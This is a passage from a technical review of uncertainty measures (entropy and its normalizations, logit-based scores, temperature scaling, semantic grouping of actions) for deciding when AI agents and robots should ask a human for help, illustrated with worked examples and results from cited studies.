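- If the person makes corrections, the method finds the directions in which the plans vary most and replaces the variation there with a small human error.
- If the person takes full control, only the human error remains.

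Each option m then receives a value

V(m) = λ(m) · (h_max − h(m)) / (h_max − h_min),

averaged over the planned time steps. Here h(m) is the remaining entropy, h_max is the entropy of a uniform distribution over the permitted movements, and h_min is that of the human error. The factor λ(m) is smaller for help that requires more effort. In their user study, it was 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice between two paths, 0.885 for corrections and 0.862 for full control.

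The next table applies these factors to a single movement between −1 and 1. The narrow paths and the human error are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.05. In one dimension, correcting the movement is the same as full control, so the table omits corrections.

| Robot's plans | No help | Choice of two | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow path | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Two separate narrow paths | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
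| Any movement equally likely | 0 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

The robot acts alone in the first case, offers two choices in the second, and hands over control in the third. Changing units adds the same amount to every entropy, and that amount cancels in the fraction, so this use of differential entropy gives the same result in metres and centimetres.

In a simulated navigation task with known sources of uncertainty, the method identified every fork in advance. It chose the right kind of help in 80.5% of steps that needed corrections and 87.0% of those that needed full control. It also proposed help in 14.4% of steps that needed none. Many errors occurred near a change in the kind of uncertainty.

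Ten people then used REALM with a real robot arm, which had to pick up a key-shaped part, fit it into a holder, and drop it in a red or blue bin. The robot couldn't see where the part was, how the holder was turned, or which bin was right. For comparison, the participants also used a simpler system that gave them full control whenever the variance of the plans exceeded a threshold. Everyone completed the task with both systems. REALM took significantly less time and human input, with no significant difference in workload, and seven of the ten preferred it. Those who preferred the simpler system liked having only one mode and more control. Hagenow and Shah also struggled to find a variance threshold that reliably triggered a handover for the choice of bin without causing unnecessary handovers.

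The method assumes that variability in the policy is generally meaningful and requires human intervention, and that the person knows the right answer. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge that the first assumption is false when a policy has learned several valid ways to do a task, but argue that their method would still help by keeping unnecessary requests small. The cost rule partly supports this argument. If picking from a short list reduces the cost of asking from 1 to 0.2, and a mistake still costs 20, the confidence needed to act without asking rises from 0.95 to 0.99, so more questions are worth asking. But the user study included only uncertainty that the person had to resolve, so it can't show how often the robot would interrupt someone to choose between two equally good paths.

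Other researchers try to identify the source of the uncertainty first. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates ambiguity about what the user wants, which a question can settle, from a robot policy's inability to do the task, which calls for retraining. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores for language models don't make this kind of distinction, even when combined, and that adding a separate classifier for ambiguous questions improved error prediction.

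The probabilities may also fail to show that human input is needed. *Why Don't You Know?* included a third version of each question, too vague to answer without clarification. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. An email agent could do the same when asked for "the invoice" from a supplier who has sent three.

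### Policies that lose a mode

Training can also remove a mode that was present in the demonstrations, which makes a policy look more certain than its data warrant. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies to push a T-shaped block that began half a turn from its target. Clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good, and every training batch contained a mirror image of each demonstration. Yet the ten policies, each trained with a different random seed, used their more common direction in an average of 97.6% of trials. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 trials.

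An even split between two directions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a split of 97.6% to 2.4% has only 0.11. The preferred direction varied between seeds, so five such policies could disagree strongly even though each put nearly all its probability on one direction. A monitor based on one policy's entropy would then let the robot act, while one based on disagreement between policies would trigger a request for help in the same situation.

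Losing a mode is harmless here as long as both directions work. It becomes dangerous if something blocks the preferred direction, or if the person should be the one choosing between the modes. For example, a policy that had lost the blue-bin mode would put every part in the red bin without asking. Hagenow and Shah found that lost modes caused many of the missed requests in their simulation.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how training pairs actions with noise. Training adds random noise to each demonstrated action, and the network learns to recover the original. Robot movements have few dimensions, so noisy versions of a clockwise and an anticlockwise push often look alike, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is close to their average. The network should separate the two directions again as the noise decreases, but it often learns this step too weakly, and small chance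 differences in training make it favour one direction. A reference calculation made directly from the demonstrations, with the same sampling steps, produced both directions about equally, so the diffusion process itself can preserve both modes.

Their remedy matches each action in a batch with nearby noise instead of random noise, so that different modes tend to start from different regions of the noise. The share of the preferred direction fell from 97.6% to 65%, and the robot covered the target just as well. In other tasks, recovering modes reduced success. In one, the demonstrations showed four equally valid ways to rotate an object. Ordinary training lost one of them and succeeded 86.7% of the time. The new training used all four but succeeded 73.3% of the time, and the recovered way worked in only 40% of attempts.

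## Entropy and its normalizations

Entropy rises when a policy has more actions to choose from, when those actions are finer-grained, and when more of them are good. A common correction divides entropy by ln K, its maximum for K actions. Like the alternatives, this removes some effects of the action set and leaves others. When K is large, it can also make a policy that is split evenly between two actions look confident.

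### Seven scores on the email menu

The table below assumes that the policy scores each version of an action separately and gives every version the same logit. The reply is equally acceptable in every column, so an ideal score would be constant across its row.

| Score | Original menu | 20 options added at logit 0 | 20 options added at logit −10 | Reply listed twice, or second good action added | Every action in five versions |
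|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, p₁ | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Entropy, H | 0.21 | 1.12 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.82 |
| Normalized entropy, H/ln K | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Effective number of options, exp(H) | 1.23 | 3.08 | 1.23 | 2.23 | 6.17 |
| Distance from uniform, ln K − H | 1.18 | 2.05 | 2.97 | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| Top-two margin, p₁ − p₂ | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
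| Maximum logit | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 |

High values mean low confidence for the three scores from H to exp(H), and high confidence for the other four. A duplicate reply and a second good action share a column because they change the probabilities in the same way. Only the maximum logit passes every test, because it doesn't depend on the other options, even those that should cause doubt.

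### Dividing by ln K

Suppose a policy gives two options a probability of 0.5 each and any other options almost none. Its entropy H is about ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Dividing H by ln K, the maximum entropy for K options, gives 1.0 when there are two options and 0.69/4.61 = 0.15 when there are 100. An agent that asks a human when this ratio exceeds 0.5 would ask in the first case and act in the second, although the policy is evenly split between two options in both.

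In general, H/ln K is below a threshold t exactly when exp(H) is below K^t. At t = 0.5, the agent acts when its effective number of options, exp(H), is below √K. That limit is 2 on a menu of 4, 10 on a menu of 100, and 27 on Paul's menu of 729 configurations. A developer who connects an agent to many irrelevant tools therefore makes it less likely to defer.

Raw entropy avoids this problem, but its thresholds are still hard to reuse. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025), which uses entropy to decide when to ask an expert, lists a separate set of candidate thresholds for each dataset, ranging from 2.5 to 9.0 for one and from 1.5 to 7.0 for another.

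Dividing entropy by ln K suits an action set that grows by combining independent decisions of the same kind. If a robot has seven axes, each with 256 bins and the same entropy h, the total entropy is 7h and the maximum is 7 ln 256, so the ratio is the same as for one axis. The chance of getting all seven axes right is still lower than for one axis.

The name "normalized entropy" also has a second meaning. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, use it for a comparison between visits to the same state. They run an agent on a task several times, average the entropy over the tokens of each action, and compute

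(H − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of H over the actions taken in that state.

In ALFWorld, the household simulation, an agent in a kitchen with 32 available actions sensibly went to look at a countertop, but an ordinary outlier test flagged the step because its entropy was high. In a state with 16 actions, the agent closed an empty cabinet it had already inspected, and the entropy was too low for the test to flag the step. Comparing each step with others from the same state corrected both judgments.

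Qi and colleagues use the score to choose steps for extra training, but it would be a risky way to decide when to ask a human. If an agent is equally unsure every time it reaches a state, its entropy there is always average, so the score stays near zero. Small groups are also a problem, and those in the question-answering tasks averaged only two or three actions. In a group of two, one score is positive and the other is equally negative, however small the difference in entropy.

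### Counting effective options

The exponential of entropy, exp(H), converts nats into a number of equally likely options. It is 2 for the coin flip on either menu, and options with negligible probability barely change it. Because exp(H) always rises with H, a threshold on H can be converted to one on exp(H), which is easier to interpret and gives the same decisions.

Policies with the same effective number of options can carry very different risks of error. If an agent gives one option a probability of 0.90 and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over 40 others, exp(H) is 2.0, the same as for the coin flip. If the policy is calibrated and exactly one option is right, the agent errs 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin flip. Entropy also depends on how finely the probability of error is divided among the options, whereas the cost rule uses only the total.

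### Distance from the uniform distribution

As a movement is divided into narrower bins, H and H/ln K keep changing, but ln K − H approaches a fixed value. The values below are for the earlier Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05 on a range from −1 to 1.

| Bins (K) | H | H/ln K | ln K − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 2.27 |
| 256 | 3.28 | 0.59 | 2.27 |
| 1,024 | 4.66 | 0.67 | 2.27 |

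Since H = ln K − 2.27 here, the normalized entropy H/ln K equals 1 − 2.27/ln K. It reaches 0.84 at a million bins and approaches 1, the value for complete ignorance, as K grows further, even though the movement is as precise as before.

The difference stays constant because it compares the policy with a reference that the designer refines along with it. It can be written as

ln K − H = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / (1/K)],

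which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the uniform distribution. Splitting every bin into m equal parts divides p(a) by m (if the density is nearly flat within a bin) and divides 1/K by m, so the ratio inside the logarithm doesn't change. Each original term becomes m terms, each with 1/m of the weight.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes used the same idea in the 1960s to correct the entropy of continuous distributions. He replaced −∫ f ln f dx with −∫ f ln(f/r) dx, where r is a reference density. Changing units from metres to centimetres rescales f and r by the same factor, so the result stays the same. With r uniform over the permitted range, the formula gives −2.27 for the Gaussian.

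The distance from uniform depends on the range of permitted movements. If a developer widens that range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] and the policy keeps producing the same Gaussian, the distance rises by ln 2 to 2.96. The robot seems more certain because the wider range adds movements to which the policy assigns almost no probability.

Dead options have the same effect on a discrete menu. The coin flip has a distance of 0 on a menu of two and ln 50 = 3.91 on a menu of 100. Complete certainty on the menu of two has a distance of only 0.69, so any threshold that lets the agent act on that certain decision also lets it act on the coin flip from the menu of 100. A reference distribution that gave dead options almost no weight would solve this, but someone would have to identify the dead options first.

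Hagenow and Shah fix both ends of the scale by comparing entropy with that of a uniform distribution and of a small human error. Mohammadpour and colleagues propose a similar scale for entropy targets in training, from the narrowest reasonable policy to the uniform one. If the narrowest useful Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.01, the entropy of the movement above is 59% of the way from uniform to narrowest, whatever the units, but widening the range to [−2, 2] raises this to 65%.

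### The gap between the two best options

The top-two margin doesn't depend directly on K, so adding options with negligible probability barely changes it. Adding options with more probability reduces it, from 0.94 to 0.78 in the first table. Subtracting logits instead of probabilities removes this effect, because the reply's logit is 3.87 above the second-highest with or without the 20 options.

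The logit gap can also hide risk because it ignores every option below the second. In the earlier example with equal rivals, the gap stays at 3 while the chance of being right falls from 0.95 with one real rival to 0.29 with 49. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that ranking cases by the logit gap can be optimal when the options below second place have far less total probability than the second. The original email menu fails this condition, because archiving and spam together are as probable as the second option. With exactly two options, p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), so the gap and the top probability contain the same information.

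Kissling and colleagues found that the probability margin had a lower calibration error than the top probability in every language model they compared. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 0.086 to 0.040. But the margin subtracts the runner-up's probability, so it can understate how often even a perfectly calibrated model is right. If such a model gives two options 0.6 and 0.4, it is right 60% of the time, but its margin is 0.2. The models in the comparison were overconfident, so much of the improvement may come from this understatement offsetting their overconfidence.

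A duplicate of the best action reduces either gap to zero if the two copies have equal probability. The policy therefore appears less confident the more equally it treats the two copies, even though equal treatment is correct.

### The maximum logit

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the largest logit, before the softmax, to detect unfamiliar images. Like Huang and Li later, they wanted a method for classifiers with many similar-looking classes. They argued that logits "are not affected by the number of classes". On a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC for unfamiliar images from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it made almost no difference (90.08% against 90.22%).

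The maximum logit is worse at detecting a classifier's own mistakes, which is a different task. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) compared confidence scores on 84 image classifiers with 1,000 classes each. The table shows how well the scores rank predictions for two of these classifiers, measured over all possible thresholds, where 0 is ideal and 1 is random.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
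|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Probability margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit after normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Neither raw entropy nor the raw maximum logit noticeably improved on the top probability for any of the 84 classifiers. In 2022, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* had similarly found that no prevalent method beat the softmax baseline across a range of realistic failures.

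The normalization in the last row subtracts the average logit and divides by a measure of the logits' overall size, with one parameter tuned on labelled examples. It produced the largest average gain, and tuning of this kind considerably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. Cattelan and Silva attribute the gains to some classifiers giving too much probability to the least likely classes. Scores that depend mainly on the largest logits avoid this error, which also explains why the logit margin did so well on EfficientNet.

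However, all 84 classifiers had the same number of classes, and the normalization makes the score depend on the set of available options again. If "overall size" is the square root of the sum of squares, the email reply scores 0.86. Adding 20 options at logit 0 raises the score to 0.97, while adding them at −10 instead lowers it to 0.60.

The raw maximum logit has no natural zero either. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same but changes the reply's score from 4.56 to 14.56. Two networks that behave identically could therefore need different thresholds.

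### What temperature scaling can correct

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Developers fit T on labelled examples, usually by maximizing the probability of the right answers. A T above 1 makes the policy less confident, and a T below 1 more confident.

One temperature can work for sets of options of different sizes. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* on CLIP, a family of models that match images with any list of written labels. They fitted one temperature per model on 1,000 labels and reused it on other label sets, including ones with 10, 100 and 397 labels. For one model, this reduced the average calibration error from 6.34% to 2.22%. Fitting a separate temperature for each label set reduced it further, to 0.91%.

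In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied 35 models. They fitted the temperature on coarse labels such as "bag" and tested it on fine ones such as "backpack", then did the reverse. Calibration was almost as good as with a temperature fitted at the matching level. In these tests each image had one right label, which is generally harder to find in a longer or finer list, so part of the fall in probability was justified. The temperature had to correct only a general tendency to be too confident or too hesitant.

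Irrelevant options dilute the probability of the best one, so the temperature T needed to offset them depends on how many there are. If one option scores 3 higher than the rest, which are all tied, giving it a probability of 0.9 requires a T of 1.37 with two options, 0.49 with 50 and 0.34 with 729. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a bound that also depends on the number of options. If the best of n items leads the second by γ, the softmax is within 2(n − 1)exp(−γ/T) of giving the best item all the weight. To keep this bound constant as n increases, γ/T must grow with ln(n − 1).

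Veličković and colleagues note that multiplying logits by ln n ignores how sharp the distribution already was, and instead adjust the temperature according to the current distribution's entropy. They wanted to help attention focus on the right item, but when used for deferral, the same adjustment could also sharpen a distribution that was spread out because of real uncertainty.

Temperature scaling cannot correct for duplicates. Two options with equal logits still have equal logits after division by T, so neither option's probability can exceed 0.5, and m copies of an option together always have m times the weight of one. Ahmmed and Tuhin fitted T = 1.11 for Laya-421M on menus without duplicates, which lowered its calibration error on those menus from 0.090 to 0.057. With five paraphrases of a wrong answer added, the error was 0.176 before scaling and 0.158 after. Adding five paraphrases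 of the right answer instead raised the total probability of its wordings from 0.81 to 0.95.

Changing the temperature can reverse which of two decisions has the higher top probability, even though it never changes which option ranks first within a decision. Suppose the best option leads by 2 logits in a decision with two options, and leads each of its 49 rivals by 5 logits in a decision with 50. At T = 1, the top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.75, so an agent that defers its least confident decisions first would defer the second decision before the first. At T = 0.5, they are 0.982 and 0.998, so it would defer the first before the second.

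### Choosing an entropy score

The best score depends on how the menus differ. If developers add options that the policy almost never picks, H and exp(H) are the safest, because H/ln K and ln K − H both indicate more confidence when only the menu has grown. If developers divide a fixed range of movement more finely, ln K − H is the right score. If they add similar, independent axes, H/ln K is suitable. A product that gets both new tools and finer movements would need a different correction for each. Duplicating only some actions distorts all four scores.

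None of the four scores distinguishes a choice between two good actions from uncertainty about which action is right. A robot that can safely pass an obstacle on either side and a robot that is guessing between two bins can have identical probabilities and logits, in which case every score in the first table is the same for both.

The same ambiguity appears in web agents. *ExpSeek* (2026) tested whether entropy could separate correct steps from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.72 for final answers but only 0.62 for the steps leading up to them, because agents exploring several paths often had high entropy even on correct steps.

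## Grouping equivalent actions before measuring confidence

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced for language models in 2023, handles duplicates by grouping outputs with the same meaning and computing entropy over the groups. This removes the effect of wording, but someone has to decide which actions count as the same.

### Ten samples, seven wordings, two acts

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure in detail:

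1. Sample several outputs for the same prompt, typically ten.
2. Compare the outputs in pairs with an entailment model, a network that judges whether one text implies another. If each implies the other, put them in the same group.
3. Add up the probability in each group. If the model reports the probability of each output, a group's share is the sum for its members divided by the sum for all samples. Otherwise it is the fraction of samples in the group.
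4. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ P(g) ln P(g).

Suppose we sample ten actions from the email agent and get seven wordings.

| Wording | Times sampled | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with the invoice attached | 3 | Reply |
| Send the invoice in a reply | 2 | Reply |
| Answer the supplier and attach the March invoice | 1 | Reply |
| Email the supplier the March invoice | 1 | Reply |
| Return a copy of the March invoice to the supplier | 1 | Reply |
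| Forward the request to accounts | 1 | Forward |
| Pass the request on to the accounts department | 1 | Forward |

The top share rises from 0.3 over the seven wordings to 0.8 over the two acts, and the entropy falls from 1.83 to 0.50 nats. By the chain rule, the difference of 1.33 nats is the average entropy among wordings of the same act.

The remaining 0.50 nats may still be distortion, because grouping by meaning separates a reply from a forward even if the manager is happy with either, as it did with the different right answers in MACE. Grouping also assumes that when an act is listed in several wordings, the policy splits the act's probability among them. If the policy instead scored each wording separately, the act's total would be inflated.

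### What makes two actions the same

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that these methods need a symmetric and transitive relation, such as "means the same as", to sort outputs into separate groups. "Close enough" is not transitive. The manager may not care whether the agent sends an email at 9:00 or 9:05, or at 9:05 or 9:10, but enough of these five-minute steps add up to a delay until evening. If actions are grouped by "close enough", the groups therefore depend on where the procedure starts.

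Entailment models learn from ordinary sentences, but actions often aren't sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries can return the same result, and that identical calls to a service can return different results if something changes between them. Whether two clicks on a web page are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested such grouping on eight language models that had to call functions with the right arguments. Grouping by entailment worked badly in their first experiments, so they grouped only identical strings. On a mixture of four kinds of task, the resulting semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for entropy without grouping. The probability of a single call, which needs no extra samples, did better than both at 0.76.

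Parsing each call into its function and arguments, so that spacing and argument order no longer matter, consistently improved the grouped scores. The benchmark also compares parsed forms to mark calls as right or wrong, so part of the improvement may come from using the same standard for grouping and marking.

Two tool calls can also use the same tool with different arguments. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of tools an agent uses from the arguments it gives them, and hypothesizes that agents are much more consistent about the tools. For example, an agent that pays an invoice in each of ten runs, but picks three different bank accounts across those runs, looks certain if its calls are grouped by tool and uncertain if they are also grouped by arguments.

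Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests sorting tool calls into six to ten broad types. One example type, "file & code execution", includes both reading and writing files. The types are meant to show at what kind of step an agent loses confidence, and they may help with that, but a monitor that treated all actions within a type as equivalent would miss the difference between reading a file and overwriting it.

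**The same effect on the world.** Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, call actions redundant if they lead from the current state to the same next state. When each action has one certain outcome, they define the redundancy score η(a) as the total probability of all other actions with the same outcome as a. They then replace the usual entropy term −ln π(a) with

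−ln(π(a) + η(a)).

If two wordings of a reply each have a probability of 0.48, merging them gives a single action with a probability of 0.96. This lowers the negative log probability from 0.73 to 0.04. The average negative log probability after merging, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is the entropy over merged actions.

Baram and colleagues train a network to infer, from the states before and after a change, which actions could have caused it, so they do not need to predict the next state. They treat any two actions that could both have caused the change as redundant, and use a redundancy score to improve exploration during training, since an ordinary entropy bonus draws an agent towards whichever outcome has the most duplicate actions.

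This definition depends on what the state includes. If the state includes only the inbox, archiving and deleting a message have the same effect. Even identically worded replies have different effects when sent at different times if the state includes the second each email was sent.

Two computer programs are equivalent exactly when they behave identically on every possible input, but no method can decide this for all programs. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and collects the conditions under which it takes each path. They search for an input on which two programs differ. If they find none within ten seconds, they group the programs together, so a difference that takes longer to find makes the model look more certain than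 it is.

The study sampled five programs per problem from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and compared the uncertainty score with the share of tests that the top program passed. On easy problems, the correlation was −0.04 with text-based grouping and −0.56 with symbolic execution. The correlation with symbolic execution was about as strong on harder problems, but only −0.24 for a weaker model. Weighting all samples equally worked about as well as using the model's own probabilities.

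Their score is not quite entropy, because it adds up −log P(g) without multiplying each term by P(g). In their example, three different wrong programs have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Ordinary entropy would be 0.005 nats, which indicates near certainty, while their score is about 7.4, which correctly indicates a problem. The result therefore supports grouping by behaviour, but the formula may explain part of it, because it heavily penalizes each additional group.

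**Grouped actions should carry the same loss for the user.** "Archive the supplier's message" and "delete the supplier's message" differ by one word, and both clear the message from the inbox. Suppose six of ten samples are "archive" and four are "delete". A method that groups them as "remove from inbox" gives an entropy of zero, so the agent acts. If the method keeps them separate, the entropy is 0.67 nats and the top share is 0.6. If the manager needs to keep the message and the agent carries out a random sample, it deletes the message 40% of the time. If a wrong action has a loss of 20 and asking has a loss of 1, acting has an expected loss of 8.

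For deferral, two actions are equivalent if swapping one for the other would never be worse for the user than being asked a question. This definition would group a reply with a forward when the manager likes both, which can't be done by comparing the actions' meanings or effects. The definition is also the hardest to apply, because the agent has to know what the manager cares about.

### Grouping robot movements

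Robot movements have no wording to compare, so researchers group them by distance. *SAFE* (2025) adapted several scores from language models to robot policies. For the grouped score, it sampled ten movements at each step and merged the closest ones until the groups were further apart than a cutoff. It then computed entropy from the group sizes. The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting failure on tasks held out from tuning. SimplerEnv, like LIBERO, is a simulated benchmark. Some π0 models have no token scores because they do not output tokens.

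| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token surprisal | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.62 |
| Average token surprisal | 0.52 | 0.58 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.58 |
| Average token entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Entropy over groups | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Variance of the samples | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

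The averages in the last column cover different sets of benchmarks. On the two benchmarks where every score applies, entropy over groups averages 0.66, which is better than the token scores, but the advantage comes entirely from π0-FAST. For OpenVLA, entropy over groups was near chance, while variance reached 0.65.

The comparison between grouping and variance is otherwise inconclusive. The results come from three random divisions of the tasks, and on SimplerEnv both scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 across those divisions, far more than the gap between the two scores. Variance also seems to have worked mainly because of the gripper. Used alone as a score, the variance of the gripper's movement averaged 0.71, compared with 0.62 for position and 0.64 for rotation. Differences between samples over whether to grasp or release are therefore informative even without grouping.

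Sampling ten movements instead of one also made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. Partly for this reason, *SAFE* proposes a learned detector that needs only one sampled movement.

### Counting different routes to an answer

Confidence can also be measured over whole sequences of actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four language-model agents 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search, retrieve a document or answer, and each attempted every question ten times. The signal was the number of distinct action sequences across the ten runs.

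| Model | Accuracy with 1–2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | Questions with 1–2 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 122 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 155 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 61 |

A limit of two sequences gave similar error rates in all four models, from 13.5% to 17.7%, although it would let Claude act on more than twice as many questions as Llama. Error rates differed much more between models when their runs varied. Llama used at least four sequences on 104 questions and still got about two-thirds of them right, so a lot of its variety was harmless.

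Hard questions cause both errors and detours, which explains some of the relationship. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between variety and errors remained significant for three models but disappeared for Claude, which was usually both consistent and right. Each model's best consistency measure had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. That measure was the number of sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the other three models.

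Gemini's results also show why the unit of comparison matters. Mehta tested a rule under which an agent answers only if three runs reach the same answer. The rule raised accuracy to 87–88% for the other three models, which answered 54–62% of questions. For Gemini, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. Its runs often agreed on a wrong answer, but variation in their routes still indicated possible errors.

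The grading also treated some equivalent answers as different. When agents answered hard questions consistently but were marked wrong, about 30% of those errors were only differences in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

An agent can search a fixed set of documents repeatedly to check whether it does the same thing each time, because searching changes nothing. For actions that do change something, such as sending an email, the agent has to compare several samples of its next action before carrying one out, or run whole sequences in a simulation.

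### How granularity returns

Grouping replaces the designer's list of actions with other choices that affect the score in much the same way. The most direct is the cutoff. For example, if a robot samples ten positions along a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13, 40 and 41 cm, the monitor might group neighbours that are no further apart than the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
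| 0.5 cm | 10 | 2.30 |
| 2 cm | 3 | 1.05 |
| 10 cm | 2 | 0.50 |
| 30 cm | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same samples, so the cutoff sets the granularity here, as bin width did earlier. *SAFE* tried several cutoffs for each model and chose the best, which included 0.01 for OpenVLA, 0.2 for π0-FAST and 1 for π0 on SimplerEnv. A cutoff of 0.01 may have put almost every distinct movement in its own group, which could explain why grouping did not help OpenVLA.

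If the score uses sample frequencies, the number of samples also limits it, because n samples can form at most n groups and the entropy of n groups cannot exceed ln n. With five samples the maximum is 1.61 nats, so a threshold of 2 nats would never trigger a question. Ten samples raise the maximum to 2.30 nats.

Small samples are also too coarse for a strict threshold. With ten samples, the largest group's share is always a multiple of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.95 requires all ten to agree. An agent that chooses its main act with probability 0.96 meets this requirement only 66% of the time, while one that chooses it with probability 0.8 still meets it 11% of the time.

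Mehta gives a bound on this sampling error. With at least 95% probability, the share observed in k independent runs is within √(ln 40 / 2k) of the true value. This margin is 0.43 for ten runs and 0.30 for twenty. The bound is conservative, but by the same formula it would take 738 runs to reduce this margin to 0.05.

Entropy has a further problem, because small samples underestimate it on average. Rare groups often fail to appear, and the calculation treats them as impossible. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe and colleagues borrow one of their solutions, which uses the number of groups seen exactly once, f₁. If k groups appear in n samples, the estimated total number of groups is

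kn/(n − f₁).

For the seven email wordings, five of which appeared once, this gives 7 × 10/(10 − 5) = 14 wordings. Both acts appeared at least twice, so the estimate for acts stays at two. A related formula corrects the entropy. It reduces the observed shares to leave room for unseen groups and gives more weight to groups that a sample of this size could easily have missed. This raises the entropy over wordings from 1.83 to 2.57 nats, above the usual limit of ln 10, but the entropy over acts only from 0.50 to 0.54.

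The formula for the number of groups divides by zero when every sample is in its own group. McCabe and colleagues handle this case with a second estimate based on how strongly the samples imply one another. They tested the combined method on five language models, using ten samples and treating the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. On HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer, the mean squared error fell from 0.09–0.68 to 0.06–0.45. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have up to 15 reference answers, it fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83.

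An uncorrected squared error of about 1.8 means the estimates on BioASQ were typically off by about 1.3 nats. The error is much larger on questions with more possible answers, so a threshold set on questions with one answer would be too lenient for questions with many. Correcting this bias would reveal more of the rise in entropy that several good answers cause.

### The objection that this is only clustering

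*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without any information about which group is right. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how tightly a model's answers cluster. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, all its answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

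They also argue that the scores depend too much on arbitrary settings and disagree about which questions are uncertain. On one set of science questions, they compared the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy shared about 24% of its list with a score based on a graph of similarities between answers, and about 15% with a score based on asking the model whether its answer is true. Two random lists would share 10%.

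One reply is that an uncertainty score should measure the model's confidence, so a confident error is a fault in the model and not in the score. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but consider such a score of little use for preventing mistakes. Another reply is that sensitivity to settings lets developers adapt a method to their risk tolerance. Chen and colleagues answer that developers can do this by adjusting the threshold, and that the underlying score should stay stable. They recommend reporting performance over the whole range of a setting instead of at its best value.

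The more practical reply is that agreement does predict accuracy. In Mehta's results, consistent answers were right far more often than inconsistent ones. Chen and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate such averages, while the errors that matter most are the consistent ones. Mehta's data support them too. In 5.5% to 10% of all tasks the agent was consistent and wrong, and these cases made up 61% of Claude's errors.

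How serious this is depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose asking a question has a loss of 1 and a mistake has a loss of 20. With an error rate of 13.5%, acting on a consistent answer has an expected loss of 2.7, so the email agent should ask even when its runs agree. If a mistake had a loss of only 5, the expected loss would be 0.675 and the agent should act. Agreement can therefore help decide when to defer if mistakes do little harm and someone has measured the error rate among consistent cases. Better grouping can't remove the errors the agent makes on every run, so it can't lower that rate below their share.

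### Committing to the coarser act

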